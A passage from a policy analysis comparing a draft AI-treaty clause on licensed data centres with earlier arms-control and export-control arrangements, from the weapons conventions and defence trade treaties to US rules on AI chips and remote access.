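Under Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, parties may not transfer biological weapons, or the means of making them, to any recipient. Under Article X they undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes. The nuclear treaty also pairs a ban on transfers with a commitment to peaceful exchange, but the biological convention has no inspectorate that could investigate an exporter's suspicions about a vaccine plant or confirm that the plant is harmless.

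The dispute under the Biological Weapons Convention has followed the same course. The Australia Group extended its controls to biological goods in 1991, and these became a major point of contention in negotiations on a protocol that would have added verification, Brockmann writes. Iran argues that sanctions are clearly incompatible with Article X and that the states imposing them must lift them. Members have been working since 2022 on a mechanism for cooperation and assistance. Judging by the chemical treaty, the mechanism is more likely to pay for training than to loosen export controls.

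The exporters' position is easier to defend here because, without inspectors, they have only their own judgement to go on. But inspection alone does not seem to be enough to stop members from controlling exports to each other, since the chemical treaty has inspectors and its members' licensing offices behave in much the same way.

### Promises nobody wrote

None of these treaties contains a duty like the one in paragraph 2 of the draft clause. The chemical treaty forbids some restrictions but does not tie that protection to particular plants that inspectors have approved. The Indian exception covers particular plants but only permits sales. Because no treaty has included a binding facility exemption, the record does not show whether exporters would ignore one. It does suggest that exporters have used whatever room the text gave them, which was considerable with terms such as "incompatible"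 and "fullest possible".

One could object that Article XI was left vague on purpose. The governments that wanted it to end licensing settled in 1992 for a word both sides could accept and a pledge outside the treaty. If the United States and its allies would not accept a firm duty for ink ingredients, they may be even less willing to accept one for AI chips. But a facility exemption would require less of them, because it would cover only buildings under constant monitoring, whereas a firm Article XI would have opened trade with whole countries on the basis of occasional inspections.

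### What would count as evidence

Supporters of Article XI hoped that exporting countries would amend their rules to favour parties to the Convention. Judged by national law, that hope failed. American regulations do treat parties better than non-parties in some respects, because the Convention itself bars members from selling the more sensitive commercial chemicals to non-parties and requires end-use certificates for others. But for many of the ingredients on the list kept by the Australia Group, a suppliers' club, the United States waives its licence requirement for members of the Group but not for parties to the Convention as such. A company in a party outside the Group needs a licence for these ingredients, however many inspections its plant has passed.

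Approval rates would be a weaker test. If A approved 98 percent of applications from licensed facilities, that might show that the exemption works, or only that A's allies own most of the facilities. The rate would be more informative in a year when A and B were quarrelling about something else. If A normally refused 2 percent of B's orders but refused 30 percent during a tariff dispute, with no new findings by the inspectors, the promise would have failed when B needed it. A rate that stayed near 2 percent would be better evidence that A keeps its promise than any declarations.

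Nobody can run this test on the chemical treaty, because the Australia Group's members share their refusals with each other in strict confidence and the OPCW has no register of them. There are no named cases in Iran's complaint, which may mean that refusals are rare or that companies quietly look for another supplier. An AI treaty could require A to tell the technical body about every refusal and every application older than 30 days, giving the date, the facility and the general ground. This would let B show a pattern without exposing A's informants.

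The most convincing evidence that a treaty limits export controls would be a case in which an exporting state reversed a refusal because of the treaty, against its own interests. None of the three treaties has a well-known example. The Indian exception comes closest to showing an effect on exporters, because fuel sales to the listed reactors began within months of the decision and would have been unlawful before it. But those suppliers wanted to sell, so the case does not show whether an exemption for data centres would change the behaviour of an unwilling exporter.

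## Defence trade treaties that exempt approved recipients

In 2007 the United States signed defence trade treaties with two of its closest allies, the United Kingdom and Australia. The treaties let American companies send military goods without an export licence to recipients on an approved list, for purposes the governments have agreed. American arms export law continued to apply to everything else. The UK treaty took effect in April 2012 and the Australian treaty in 2013. This arrangement is closer to a facility exemption than the controls of the supplier clubs behind the chemical and nuclear treaties, which include states that distrust some of their fellow treaty members.

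### Getting onto the list

The State Department controls American arms exports through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, parts, services and technical data. Showing a controlled drawing to a foreign engineer counts as an export. Negotiating a new licence, or changing an old one, could take up to nine months, according to the Australian Government's *Post Implementation Review* (2015) of its defence trade treaty with the United States.

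The treaties replace those licences with membership of an "Approved Community". Under the UK Government's *Treaty concerning Defense Trade Cooperation* (2007), an American company belongs if it has registered with the State Department and may lawfully export arms. For a British company to belong, the British government must accredit the company and its specific sites, and both governments must then agree to add them to the community's list. Employees who handle the goods need a security clearance and a reason to see them.

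The Australian procedure is similar, and the Australian Department of Defence's *Australian Community membership* sets out the criteria. Officials examine the applicant's export record, its foreign ownership, its staff clearances and whether it has a building that can protect the goods. They also check whether the applicant does, or expects to do, work that the treaty covers. They then send the application to the United States for a joint decision. Members assess their own compliance every year, report any loss or theft, and let defence officials enter their premises.

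The United States therefore stopped deciding on each shipment but still decides on each recipient. Either government can later have a British company removed from the list, even without a breach, if it considers this to be in its national interests and has consulted the other. The treaty bars the two governments from taking any dispute to a court or third party. If an AI treaty copied this rule, A could not refuse B's data centre a shipment of chips, but it could get the same result by removing the data centre from the list.

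### Purposes, exclusions and onward transfer

The goods must be for one of four purposes: combined military or counter-terrorism operations, joint defence research and production programmes, agreed projects in which the British government is the end user, or use by the American government. The two governments name the operations, programmes and projects in separate documents that they can amend without renegotiating the treaty. An exporter of aircraft parts, for example, can therefore check whether the aircraft is listed and does not have to judge whether the buyer's intentions are peaceful.

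A second list excludes sensitive technologies from the treaty, so exporters still need licences for them. Exporters may also apply for a licence even when the treaty would let them ship without one.

Once in Britain, the goods can move between approved companies without further American permission. Moving them to anyone else, inside or outside the country, requires the British government's authorisation. The British government will ask to see American approval first, with a few agreed exceptions. Companies must keep detailed records of every movement and produce them on request, and the governments may check the goods after delivery.

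The treaty also relies on the host's criminal law. British officials must ensure that goods arriving under it are marked "Restricted USML" (for US Munitions List), which brings them under the Official Secrets Act. According to the State Department's overview in the US Senate's *Treaty with United Kingdom Concerning Defense Trade Cooperation* (2007), an unauthorised transfer would break both that Act and American law. Paragraph 5 of the draft AI clause forbids an operator to pass on its chips but does not oblige B to make this a crime. A would have good reason to ask B to do so, since A's police cannot make arrests in B.

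### Nearly five years to change American law

The United States and Britain used a treaty partly to avoid a statutory requirement. Under section 38(j) of the Arms Export Control Act, the president may exempt a country from licensing only if it has agreed to adopt export controls at least comparable to America's. Britain was not going to rewrite its controls, so the two governments relied on the Official Secrets Act and a treaty.

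The US Senate received the UK treaty in September 2007, and its foreign relations committee was still holding hearings on it in December 2009. The Bush administration had told the Senate that the treaty was self-executing, meaning that ratification alone would change American law. But when the Senate approved the treaty in September 2010, it declared that the treaty was not self-executing. Congress then passed a separate act that year, which according to *Senate Report 111-302* was meant to give the president a statutory basis for carrying out the treaty.

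The US State Department still had to write the exemptions into its regulations. Its *Implementation of the Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2013) did this for Australia, a year after the UK treaty took effect. Australia also had to pass its own act and make its own regulations.

An AI treaty would probably go through the same steps. If A signed a facility exemption but its legislature did not amend the export control law, A's officials would have to keep refusing licences as that law directed, and A would be in breach from the first day. Drafters could avoid this by providing that B need not admit inspectors until A's exemption becomes law.

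### Members who never shipped anything

By June 2015 the Australian side of the community had 48 members, 36 of them companies and the rest government agencies, and another 23 companies had applied to join. The Australian government surveyed the members that March, and 22 replied. Only six of the 22 had used the treaty to send or receive anything, though 20 said they would recommend it to other companies.

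The sample is small, and the treaty was less than two years old. Better figures do not seem to exist. They would usually come from licence applications, but companies shipping under the exemption file none. Members did not have to report their transactions either, so the Australian government could not count them. The MIRI draft AI treaty would avoid this problem because its technical body would register every transfer of chips.

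Members' comments on the survey give some reasons for the low use. One was still waiting for security clearances. Another had not known that it could ask the government to add projects to the approved list. A third wanted more outreach in the United States, where it found "a high level of reluctance and fear of using the Treaty". The fear is understandable, because an exporter using the exemption has no licence to show that the shipment is legal. It has to decide for itself that the goods, the recipient and the project all qualify, and a wilful violation of the Arms Export Control Act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

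Even when the treaty worked, it did not save much. Using a model rather than accounts, the Australian government estimated that its 33 industry members would together save about 633,000 Australian dollars a year, or roughly 19,000 dollars each, by using the treaty instead of ordinary licences.

The treaties also covered a modest share of the trade. In the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026), a State Department official says that the "vast majority" of US–Australia defence trade goes through Foreign Military Sales, in which the US government sells to the foreign government. The treaties did not change that process. Their coverage then shrank when the Obama administration moved many less sensitive items from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, where the treaties did not apply.

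A further reason is that licences were slow to get but rarely refused. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-U.K. Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty Merits Early Consideration*, which urged the Senate to approve the UK treaty, stated that the United States approved over 99.9 percent of licence requests for the two countries in a typical year. Heritage had reason to present the treaties as harmless, but even a somewhat lower rate would mean that they mainly removed paperwork. B's complaint about chips is that A might refuse a licence, so the treaties are little help in assessing it.

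### The wider exemption of 2024

In 2021, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a defence partnership to build nuclear-powered submarines for Australia and develop other advanced military technology. The partnership gave them a reason to try again. Congress passed a law in December 2023 that required a new exemption once the president had certified that the two allies' export controls met American standards. Australia tightened its law to qualify. The certification came in August 2024, and the exemption began on 1 September.

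The new exemption drops the lists of approved projects. A company that is an "Authorised User" can receive most military goods from another user, or from any eligible American exporter, for any work. The final version, in the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), requires no special marking. The transfer must stay within the three countries and below the value at which the president has to notify Congress. Sending the goods on to a fourth country still needs American authorisation. Because the exemption is much simpler than the 2007 treaty, the Australian Department of Defence now advises companies to consider it first.

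Membership grew quickly in Australia, which transferred its existing treaty members, and more slowly in Britain. In May 2025, Australia had 344 authorised users and Britain had 98, with 171 more British applications in progress, according to ministerial answers reported by the trade publication Naval Technology. By October, a British trade association estimated about 600 in Australia and 250 in Britain (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). In December, the State Department reported over 700 for the two countries.

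These figures don't measure how much the members ship. The American side cannot supply a membership count because registered exporters belong automatically, and the UK Ministry of Defence told Parliament in *AUKUS* (2025) that it had no access to the number. The State Department predicted that the exemption would lead to "far fewer" licence applications but published no count with the prediction.

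Companies' accounts are mixed. Harry Holt of Babcock, a large British naval contractor, told the committee that the user community was working well and let the firm do things "a little faster". Matthew Evans of techUK, which represents technology companies, described a strong "cultural hesitancy" about anything involving ITAR. Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS/ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025) quotes a blunter view from industry, which a committee member had relayed the month before: "There may be an approved list, but we still cannot really do anything."

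The list of excluded technologies is part of the trouble. Tom Corben, a researcher who follows the partnership, called it "an exemption from the exemption" that caught many of the technologies the three countries most wanted to share, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025). The State Department found a milder effect when it checked three months of licence requests for Britain and Australia. The list would have excluded about 18 percent of them from the exemption, and the department processed those in 16.6 days on average.

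Both can be right, because a tally of requests counts a routine spare part the same as a missile design. The State Department's figure leaves another 82 percent of requests. If exporters made those after the exemption began, many were asking for licences they may not have needed. Some would have had other reasons to apply, such as a recipient who was not yet an authorised user.

In February 2026 senior American and Australian officials exchanged letters about companies' habit of applying for licences when they could use the AUKUS exemption. In April the House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) called for greater use of the exemption by British companies, especially small ones. In August, when the exemption was almost two years old, the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment* (2026), a fact sheet written jointly with its American counterpart,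 said that companies should use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications". Foreign Military Sales remain outside the reform. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service (2026) in January that the department was not changing that process for Australia or Britain.

### Certified companies in the European Union

The European Union tried a version in which the host government chooses the recipients. Directive 2009/43/EC, which member states had to apply from mid-2012, covers transfers of defence goods within the Union. Each government must publish general licences that any supplier on its territory can use to ship listed goods, including one for deliveries to companies in other member states that those states' governments have certified.

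A company gets its certificate from its own government, and the other governments must recognise it. The government looks at the company's record on export restrictions, its ability to integrate parts into larger systems, and its internal compliance programme. A senior executive has to take personal responsibility for transfers. The certificate lasts up to five years, and the government checks the company at least every three years.

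When the European Commission reviewed the directive in 2016, only several dozen companies held certificates, in an industry with well over a thousand small and medium-sized firms. Many of those firms make parts and do not integrate systems, so they could not easily qualify. Each exporting government had also written its own general licence, with different goods and conditions, so a certified German company might be able to receive a product under France's licence but not under Italy's. Large companies often stayed with global licences, which cover many shipments to named recipients, because their staff already knew how to use them.

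The European result matters to B because a duty to exempt licensed facilities would be worth much less if each exporting member decided which chips it covered. Paragraph 2 of the draft clause covers all AI chips, and the directive's results are a reason to keep that scope and put any exclusions in the treaty's annex.

Under the directive, a government that sees a serious risk that a certified company will break the conditions must first ask the company's own government to look into it. If the doubts persist, the exporting government may suspend its general licence for that company, and it must tell the other members and the Commission why. The suspending government alone decides when its doubts are over. Paragraph 7 of the draft clause has a similar sequence, but A would have to resume deliveries after 30 days unless the technical body confirmed a breach.

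### Canada loses part of its exemption

The United States has long let many unclassified military goods go to Canada without a licence. In April 1999 the State Department removed several categories of munitions from this exemption. It was responding to what it called unauthorised exports and re-exports of American goods that had gone to Canada under the exemption.

In a settlement that October, Canada agreed to improve its export controls and the United States agreed to revise its own. Canada began requiring companies that handle controlled goods to register with the government, and in 2001 the State Department significantly widened the exemption again. Today a recipient must be a Canadian government body or a registered person. Any transfer to a destination outside the United States, or to someone else within Canada, needs the State Department's prior approval.

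Both sides in the AI dispute can use this case. B can point out that the United States acted alone against a close ally, and that honest Canadian buyers of the affected goods lost their exemption along with the dishonest ones. A can point out that cutting the exemption worked, since Canada repaired its controls within about two years.

The Canadian case also exposes a gap in paragraph 7, which lets A pause deliveries to one facility. That is the right remedy for one dishonest operator, but it would not have fixed the faults in Canada's own controls, which were part of the problem there. If B's law let any operator resell chips without fear of prosecution, A would have to build a separate case against each facility. Drafters could let the technical body suspend the exemption for a whole country until it fixes a specified fault in its law.

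### From arms makers to data centres

These arrangements differ mainly in who approves the recipients and who can take the benefit away.

| Arrangement | Who approves recipients | Protected uses | Who can end the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 treaty with the UK | Both governments | Agreed operations, programmes and government projects | Either government, company by company |
| AUKUS exemption | Host government, then the US | Any, for goods not on the excluded list | The US, under its own law |
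| EU directive | The recipient's own government | Set by each exporter's general licence | The exporting government, by suspension |
| Canadian exemption | Canada, by registration | Use by a qualified Canadian recipient | The US, by changing its rules |
| Draft AI clause | The technical body | Those in the treaty's annex | The technical body, though A may pause deliveries for 30 days |

In each of the first four, the exporting state can withdraw the benefit on its own judgement. The draft clause would take that power away, so A would be giving up more to B than the United States gave up to Britain. Governments have shown that they can run a list of approved recipients, but not that they will accept one they cannot edit, and the allies' experience gives no reason to think they would be easy to persuade.

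The difference in trust explains much of this. Britain and Australia exchange intelligence with the United States, fight alongside it and protect its military secrets under their own criminal law. An AI treaty would include states that A distrusts, so A would have to rely on inspection for the confidence that alliance provides in the defence treaties. Chips are easier to inspect than blueprints, which anyone can photograph.

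It is harder to check how a chip is used than how a defence part is used. A part for a listed aircraft goes into that aircraft, but a chip delivered for medical imaging can run something else the same day. The defence treaties also restrict access to people with a clearance and a need to know, and a data centre that rents computing power to thousands of customers could not restrict access in that way. Some operators that serve only themselves, such as a hospital group or a national laboratory, could qualify under such a rule. An AI treaty that began with them would be closer to the defence treaties than one that began with commercial cloud providers.

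The number of recipients also matters, because each one takes work to approve. Britain's list grew from 98 users to about 250 in the five months to October 2025, or about 30 a month. At that rate, approving 1,000 data centres would take almost three years, and the chips they were waiting for might be useful for only four years. The MIRI threshold of 16 H100s would cover university clusters and could bring in far more than 1,000 sites. Limiting the exemption to large facilities would require far fewer approvals and focus inspections on the sites with most of the chips. The United States has also tried approved-user schemes for chip buyers.

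Sellers would need some protection too. Under paragraph 6 of the draft clause, an operator may treat an export licence as granted if A has not answered within 30 days. The record of the defence treaties suggests that a chipmaker's lawyers would not let it ship just because A had not replied. A short confirmation from the technical body, which A's courts would have to accept as a defence, would replace the written licence that a seller does not get under an exemption.

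The largest difference is commercial. The 2007 treaties serve governments buying for common purposes, and an American company that sends parts to a British shipyard is usually helping an ally buy American equipment. Chips sent to B may help B's cloud companies take customers from A's, or help B's developers catch up with A's. A would then have an economic motive for refusing chips that it rarely had for refusing aircraft parts. It might act on that motive by adding the newest chips to the list of excluded technologies, which would look like ordinary caution.

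## Trusted data centres approved by one government

A could approve data centres in B without signing a treaty, by naming their operators in its own regulations and letting them order chips without a licence for each shipment. The United States has tried this several times, so B can look at what happened to the approved buyers. If they kept their access for as long as they met the conditions, a facility exemption would add little to this arrangement.

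### Chip factories in China

In 2007 BIS created the status of validated end user, at first for civilian companies in China. A company with this status could receive specified American goods without individual export licences. In return it had to use them only for civilian purposes, keep records and let American officials visit. A committee drawn from several US departments approved companies by unanimous vote and could remove them by majority vote.

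The status became much more valuable after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China. BIS gave them a one-year reprieve and then, in October 2023, extended their validated status to much of the equipment they needed, with no end date. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, received the status for its Nanjing factory in 2024.

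In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from the Korean companies' factories, and TSMC learned soon afterwards that it would lose its status too. The withdrawals took effect on 31 December. BIS objected that foreign-owned factories in China had a privilege that no American-owned factory had. It did not accuse the companies of breaking their conditions. It was willing to license what the existing factories needed to keep running, but not expansions or upgrades, and the companies received annual approvals for 2026.

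This case is only partly relevant to data centres, because the companies were bringing chipmaking equipment into the country that American controls chiefly target, and the draft clause would not protect such equipment anywhere. The procedure is still relevant to hosts. The approval had no end date, but BIS changed its mind and gave the owners of factories worth billions of dollars four months to adjust.

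### The AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2024 BIS opened the programme to data centres outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. An operator had to disclose its customers, explain how it would protect the site, report regularly and accept inspections, and the host government had to give assurances. This is the closest any exporting country has come to issuing its own facility licence, since officials would check a particular operator and then let it buy chips without applying for a licence each time. But only American officials could grant the status, and they could revoke it.

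The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the scheme in January 2025, little more than three months after the scheme began. It extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers. It also split the data-centre approval into a "universal" and a "national" status, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Companies based in the United States or one of 18 favoured countries could get universal status, which let them build almost anywhere. They had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power at home or in the favoured countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. National status let an operator build in one country, up to a ceiling that would have reached about 320,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027.

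If B was outside the favoured group, an order for 50,000 H100s would have used up the whole allowance shared by B's universities and other buyers without approved status. If the operator had national status, the order would have counted against its own, larger ceiling. Small buyers had a separate route and could each import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Multiple Rules Targeting Technology Sector*. That is about 1,700 H100s.

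Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defended the rule as a way to keep the technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, replied that it would do nothing for American security and would control technology already found in gaming computers (FedScoop, *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*). Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It objected that the rule burdened industry and damaged diplomatic relations by treating partners as "second-tier" (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*).

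The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear during that time which of the elements that restated older BIS guidance remained valid. The baseline security obligations for approved operators were not due to begin until January 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025), so the government stopped enforcing the scheme before finding out whether they worked.

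### Access by negotiation in the Gulf

The administration negotiated separately with its most important customers. In May 2025 it signed a framework for AI cooperation with the United Arab Emirates. BIS approved chips for the Emirati government and certain companies, and the Emirates committed to matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). Saudi Arabia made a similar deal and had to give government-to-government assurances. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

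In July 2026 BIS turned the Emirati arrangement into a regulation. Exports of AI chips to the Emirates still need a licence, but the rule exempts listed buyers, including Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. G42 and its cloud business Core42 are also listed, but only for 270 days. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). Their current approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts (Mondaq, *Moving Up The Country Ladder*, 2026).

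Other Emirati companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. BIS will consider their compliance record and capabilities, as well as American national security and foreign policy interests. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes the application process as undefined. Legal 500 reports that BIS still reviews licence applications from buyers who are not on the list with a presumption of approval.

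This has gone very well for the Emirates. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences for chips exported to them, and in 2026 it placed them in a group of countries otherwise made up mostly of close allies. This took no treaty, and one that fixed their position in 2023 might have left them worse off. But few other hosts could make the same case, because BIS justified the change by the Emirates' military partnership with the United States, including their support for Operation Epic Fury, an American military campaign, as well as by their promise to prevent diversion.

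G42's treatment is odder. It had given up its Chinese holdings and built a regulated environment to American requirements, which is roughly what a treaty's inspectors would ask, yet its approval was for nine months. Becoming an American company would let it keep that approval without making its data centres any more secure. A might understandably prefer an owner that its own courts can punish, but B's operators can't all become American, whereas they can improve their security.

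### The draft of March 2026

The next attempt would have applied to allies and everyone else alike. A draft seen by Reuters, which The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* describes, set conditions that became stricter as the installation grew:

| Chips | Condition under the draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | No licence if the seller monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that stops them joining a larger cluster |
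| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by American export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Possibly investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The lower steps resemble a treaty's safeguards. B's government would have had to vouch for the operator ordering 50,000 chips, and a site four times as large might have had inspectors. The condition for the largest sites is different because building a data centre in Texas does not keep chips in B away from a rival's army. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, thought the rule could help prevent diversion, and also said its global reach raised concerns that the government meant to use it to bargain with allies.

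The Commerce Department sent the draft to other agencies on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026) quotes a former official's guess that the administration was divided over how to combine dominance in AI with national security. The rule never took effect, so nobody lost an approval. A government that began negotiating assurances because of the draft would have had 15 days before it was withdrawn.

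The June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models, by contrast, came without warning and cut off foreign users for weeks.

### Rented chips and the November rule

By then Chinese companies were renting computing time from data centres in nearby countries to use advanced chips that they could not lawfully buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, well beyond what their economies would suggest, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of the chips may have gone on to China, but renting was simpler and appeared to be legal.

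On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, a kind of regulation that takes effect before the government considers public comments. It came into force on 19 November. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is highly unusual.

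The rule's main control limits remote access to 12 million TPP for companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Anyone who knowingly supplies AI chips to a data centre outside the United States that exceeds this limit needs an export licence. BIS decides applications case by case. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s would exceed the limit. Because the limit is a fixed amount of computing power, it will take fewer chips to exceed it as chips improve.

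B's facility has 50,000 H100s on order and one tenant from C. If C is on the restricted list and the tenant rents 1,000 chips, or about 15.8 million TPP, the supplier needs a licence for all the chips going to the facility, not only the tenant's. If the operator cuts the tenant back to 757 chips, this control no longer applies. A can therefore influence who uses the computers without refusing the whole order. The draft clause tries to achieve the same thing through its annex.

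Operators cannot easily avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, even if only a network connects them. The limit also applies to a customer from an unrestricted country that is training models for a Chinese company. Suppliers must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The only general exception is for systems that do nothing but rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops.

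The control also applies to chips already installed. If an operator starts renting more than the permitted amount to restricted customers, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule binds whoever has the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them, and does not exempt American-owned data centres abroad. Data centres inside the United States are exempt because, as National Law Review explains, their chips have never left the country, so a Chinese company could rent them without triggering the rule. American officials can watch a domestic data centre more closely than a foreign one, but B's cloud companies will notice that the restriction sends customers to their American competitors.

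Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue serving them without one, they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 reports that the rule does not settle what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no answer. Paragraph 6 of the draft clause would settle a similar question, about new shipments, in the operator's favour.

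### Old rules with a new meaning

BIS also reinterpreted an existing rule. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to another country "for an entity" based in China. BIS now maintains that this always covered chips for data centres where a China-based company was the main remote user, with more than half the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

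The industry had reason to think large rentals were lawful before BIS announced that they had been unlawful all along. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Morrison Foerster calls the new assertions about past deployments "contestable". BIS had given a much narrower warning in May 2025, when it told exporters to be suspicious of data centres that trained models for Chinese companies, in case the models served weapons programmes or military intelligence.

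WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority to issue all of the rule, partly because BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. A court might therefore strike down part of the rule. An operator deciding whether to drop a large Chinese customer before February has to plan both for that and for the whole rule staying in force.

### Five countries and one exception

Under the second part of the November rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to almost any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. They do not need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but they must report each of these transactions by the first business day of the next month.

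If two identical data centres in Malaysia both served local hospitals, the American-owned one could receive 10,000 chips and the supplier would file a report. The Malaysian-owned one would have to wait for BIS to weigh American security and foreign policy, the strength of Malaysia's export controls, and Malaysia's cooperation with BIS on enforcement. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out these factors. The data centre's own conduct may help, but it has little control over the other factors. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* predicts the same two-tier system in Singapore.

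The exporting country can also fail to cooperate. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations into chip shipments, despite repeated requests. If BIS counts poor cooperation against Singapore, a Singaporean operator could be penalised for a dispute between the two countries' law enforcement agencies. A treaty's technical body might hear both sides before deciding.

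The consequences for hosts may be large. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. On the day after the announcement, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies exposed to the industry, fell by nearly 20 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. But part of that loss must reflect the expected departure of Chinese tenants, and a treaty that capped remote access would have hurt the same investors.

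The Emirates kept their July list, although the limit on remote access applies there too. Hosts elsewhere lost the data-centre version of validated end-user status, which the rule abolished when it formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The general programme survives, but a careful operator in Malaysia can no longer join a scheme designed for data centres. Singapore's government has said that it is looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for its companies. The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower export status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

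### Why the approvals changed

The rental problem gives defenders of national discretion a good argument. Few people drafting a treaty in early 2023 would have thought to limit remote access, and a facility exemption written then might have obliged the United States to keep supplying data centres whose main customers were Chinese. BIS could close the gap without the agreement of China or anyone else.

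The government was slow to act, however. Officials had worried about rentals for years, but when the government decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, it also set aside restrictions that would have limited rentals to China. Eighteen months later it introduced a limit of less than half the yearly amount that the Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import without a licence. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributes the new rule to the scandal over the relationship between Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier, and a former executive of Megaspeed, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Doshi served the other party's administration and may be too harsh, but a host cannot predict whether another scandal will lead to new restrictions.

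The other changes had less to do with new threats:

| Approval or rule | How long it lasted | Reason given for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Validated status for the Korean factories, as extended in 2023 | About 26 months | Foreign factories had a privilege that American ones lacked |
| Data-centre version of validated status | About 25 months on paper | Repealed together with the Diffusion Rule |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Four months until the government stopped enforcing it | Burden on industry and offence to partners |
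| March 2026 draft | 15 days | None |
| Listing of G42 and Core42 | 270 days, unless BIS extends it | Not ended, but due to expire in April 2027 |

None of the changes was made because an approved operator broke its conditions. That matters more to B than the number of changes, because an operator can protect itself against a rule about conduct by following it, but doing so would not have saved any of these approvals. None of the completed schemes lasted the four years for which a chip may be useful.

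Malaysia and Thailand attracted data-centre investment without a treaty guaranteeing them chips. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit since 2021, according to IBTimes UK, and Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion by February 2026. This is a serious objection to the claim that countries can't develop an industry without guaranteed chips. But at the time those countries could buy the chips without an export licence, and they had not had to accept international inspectors or limits on training in return. A government asked to accept both will want to know what it gets if the exporter changes its mind.

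### What a treaty could keep

An exporter could try to make its own approvals more dependable. BIS might grant a status for five years, revoke it only for a breach, and let approved operators keep using chips they already have under the old conditions. Lenders would like that, and it would not require negotiating with China. But the same government could amend the regulation containing these terms. A statute would be harder to change, but Congress could still repeal it, and B would have no say.

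The draft clause would be compatible with part of the November rule. The clause's annex could include the rule's limit of 12 million TPP for tenants from listed countries, its customer checks and its provision on changes of use. A licensed facility would get its chips if it met these conditions and lose the clause's protection if it did not. But A could not use the licence requirement for the five countries to withhold chips for covered purposes from a licensed facility in Malaysia. It also could not favour American owners over Malaysian ones if that left the Malaysian facility without chips.

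Members would need a quick way to amend the annex when the next loophole appears. They could let A impose a provisional 90-day limit that applies equally to every licensed facility, and require the technical body to confirm it or let it lapse. This process would have been fast enough to deal with rentals, which had been growing for years, though perhaps not with a threat that emerged in a week.

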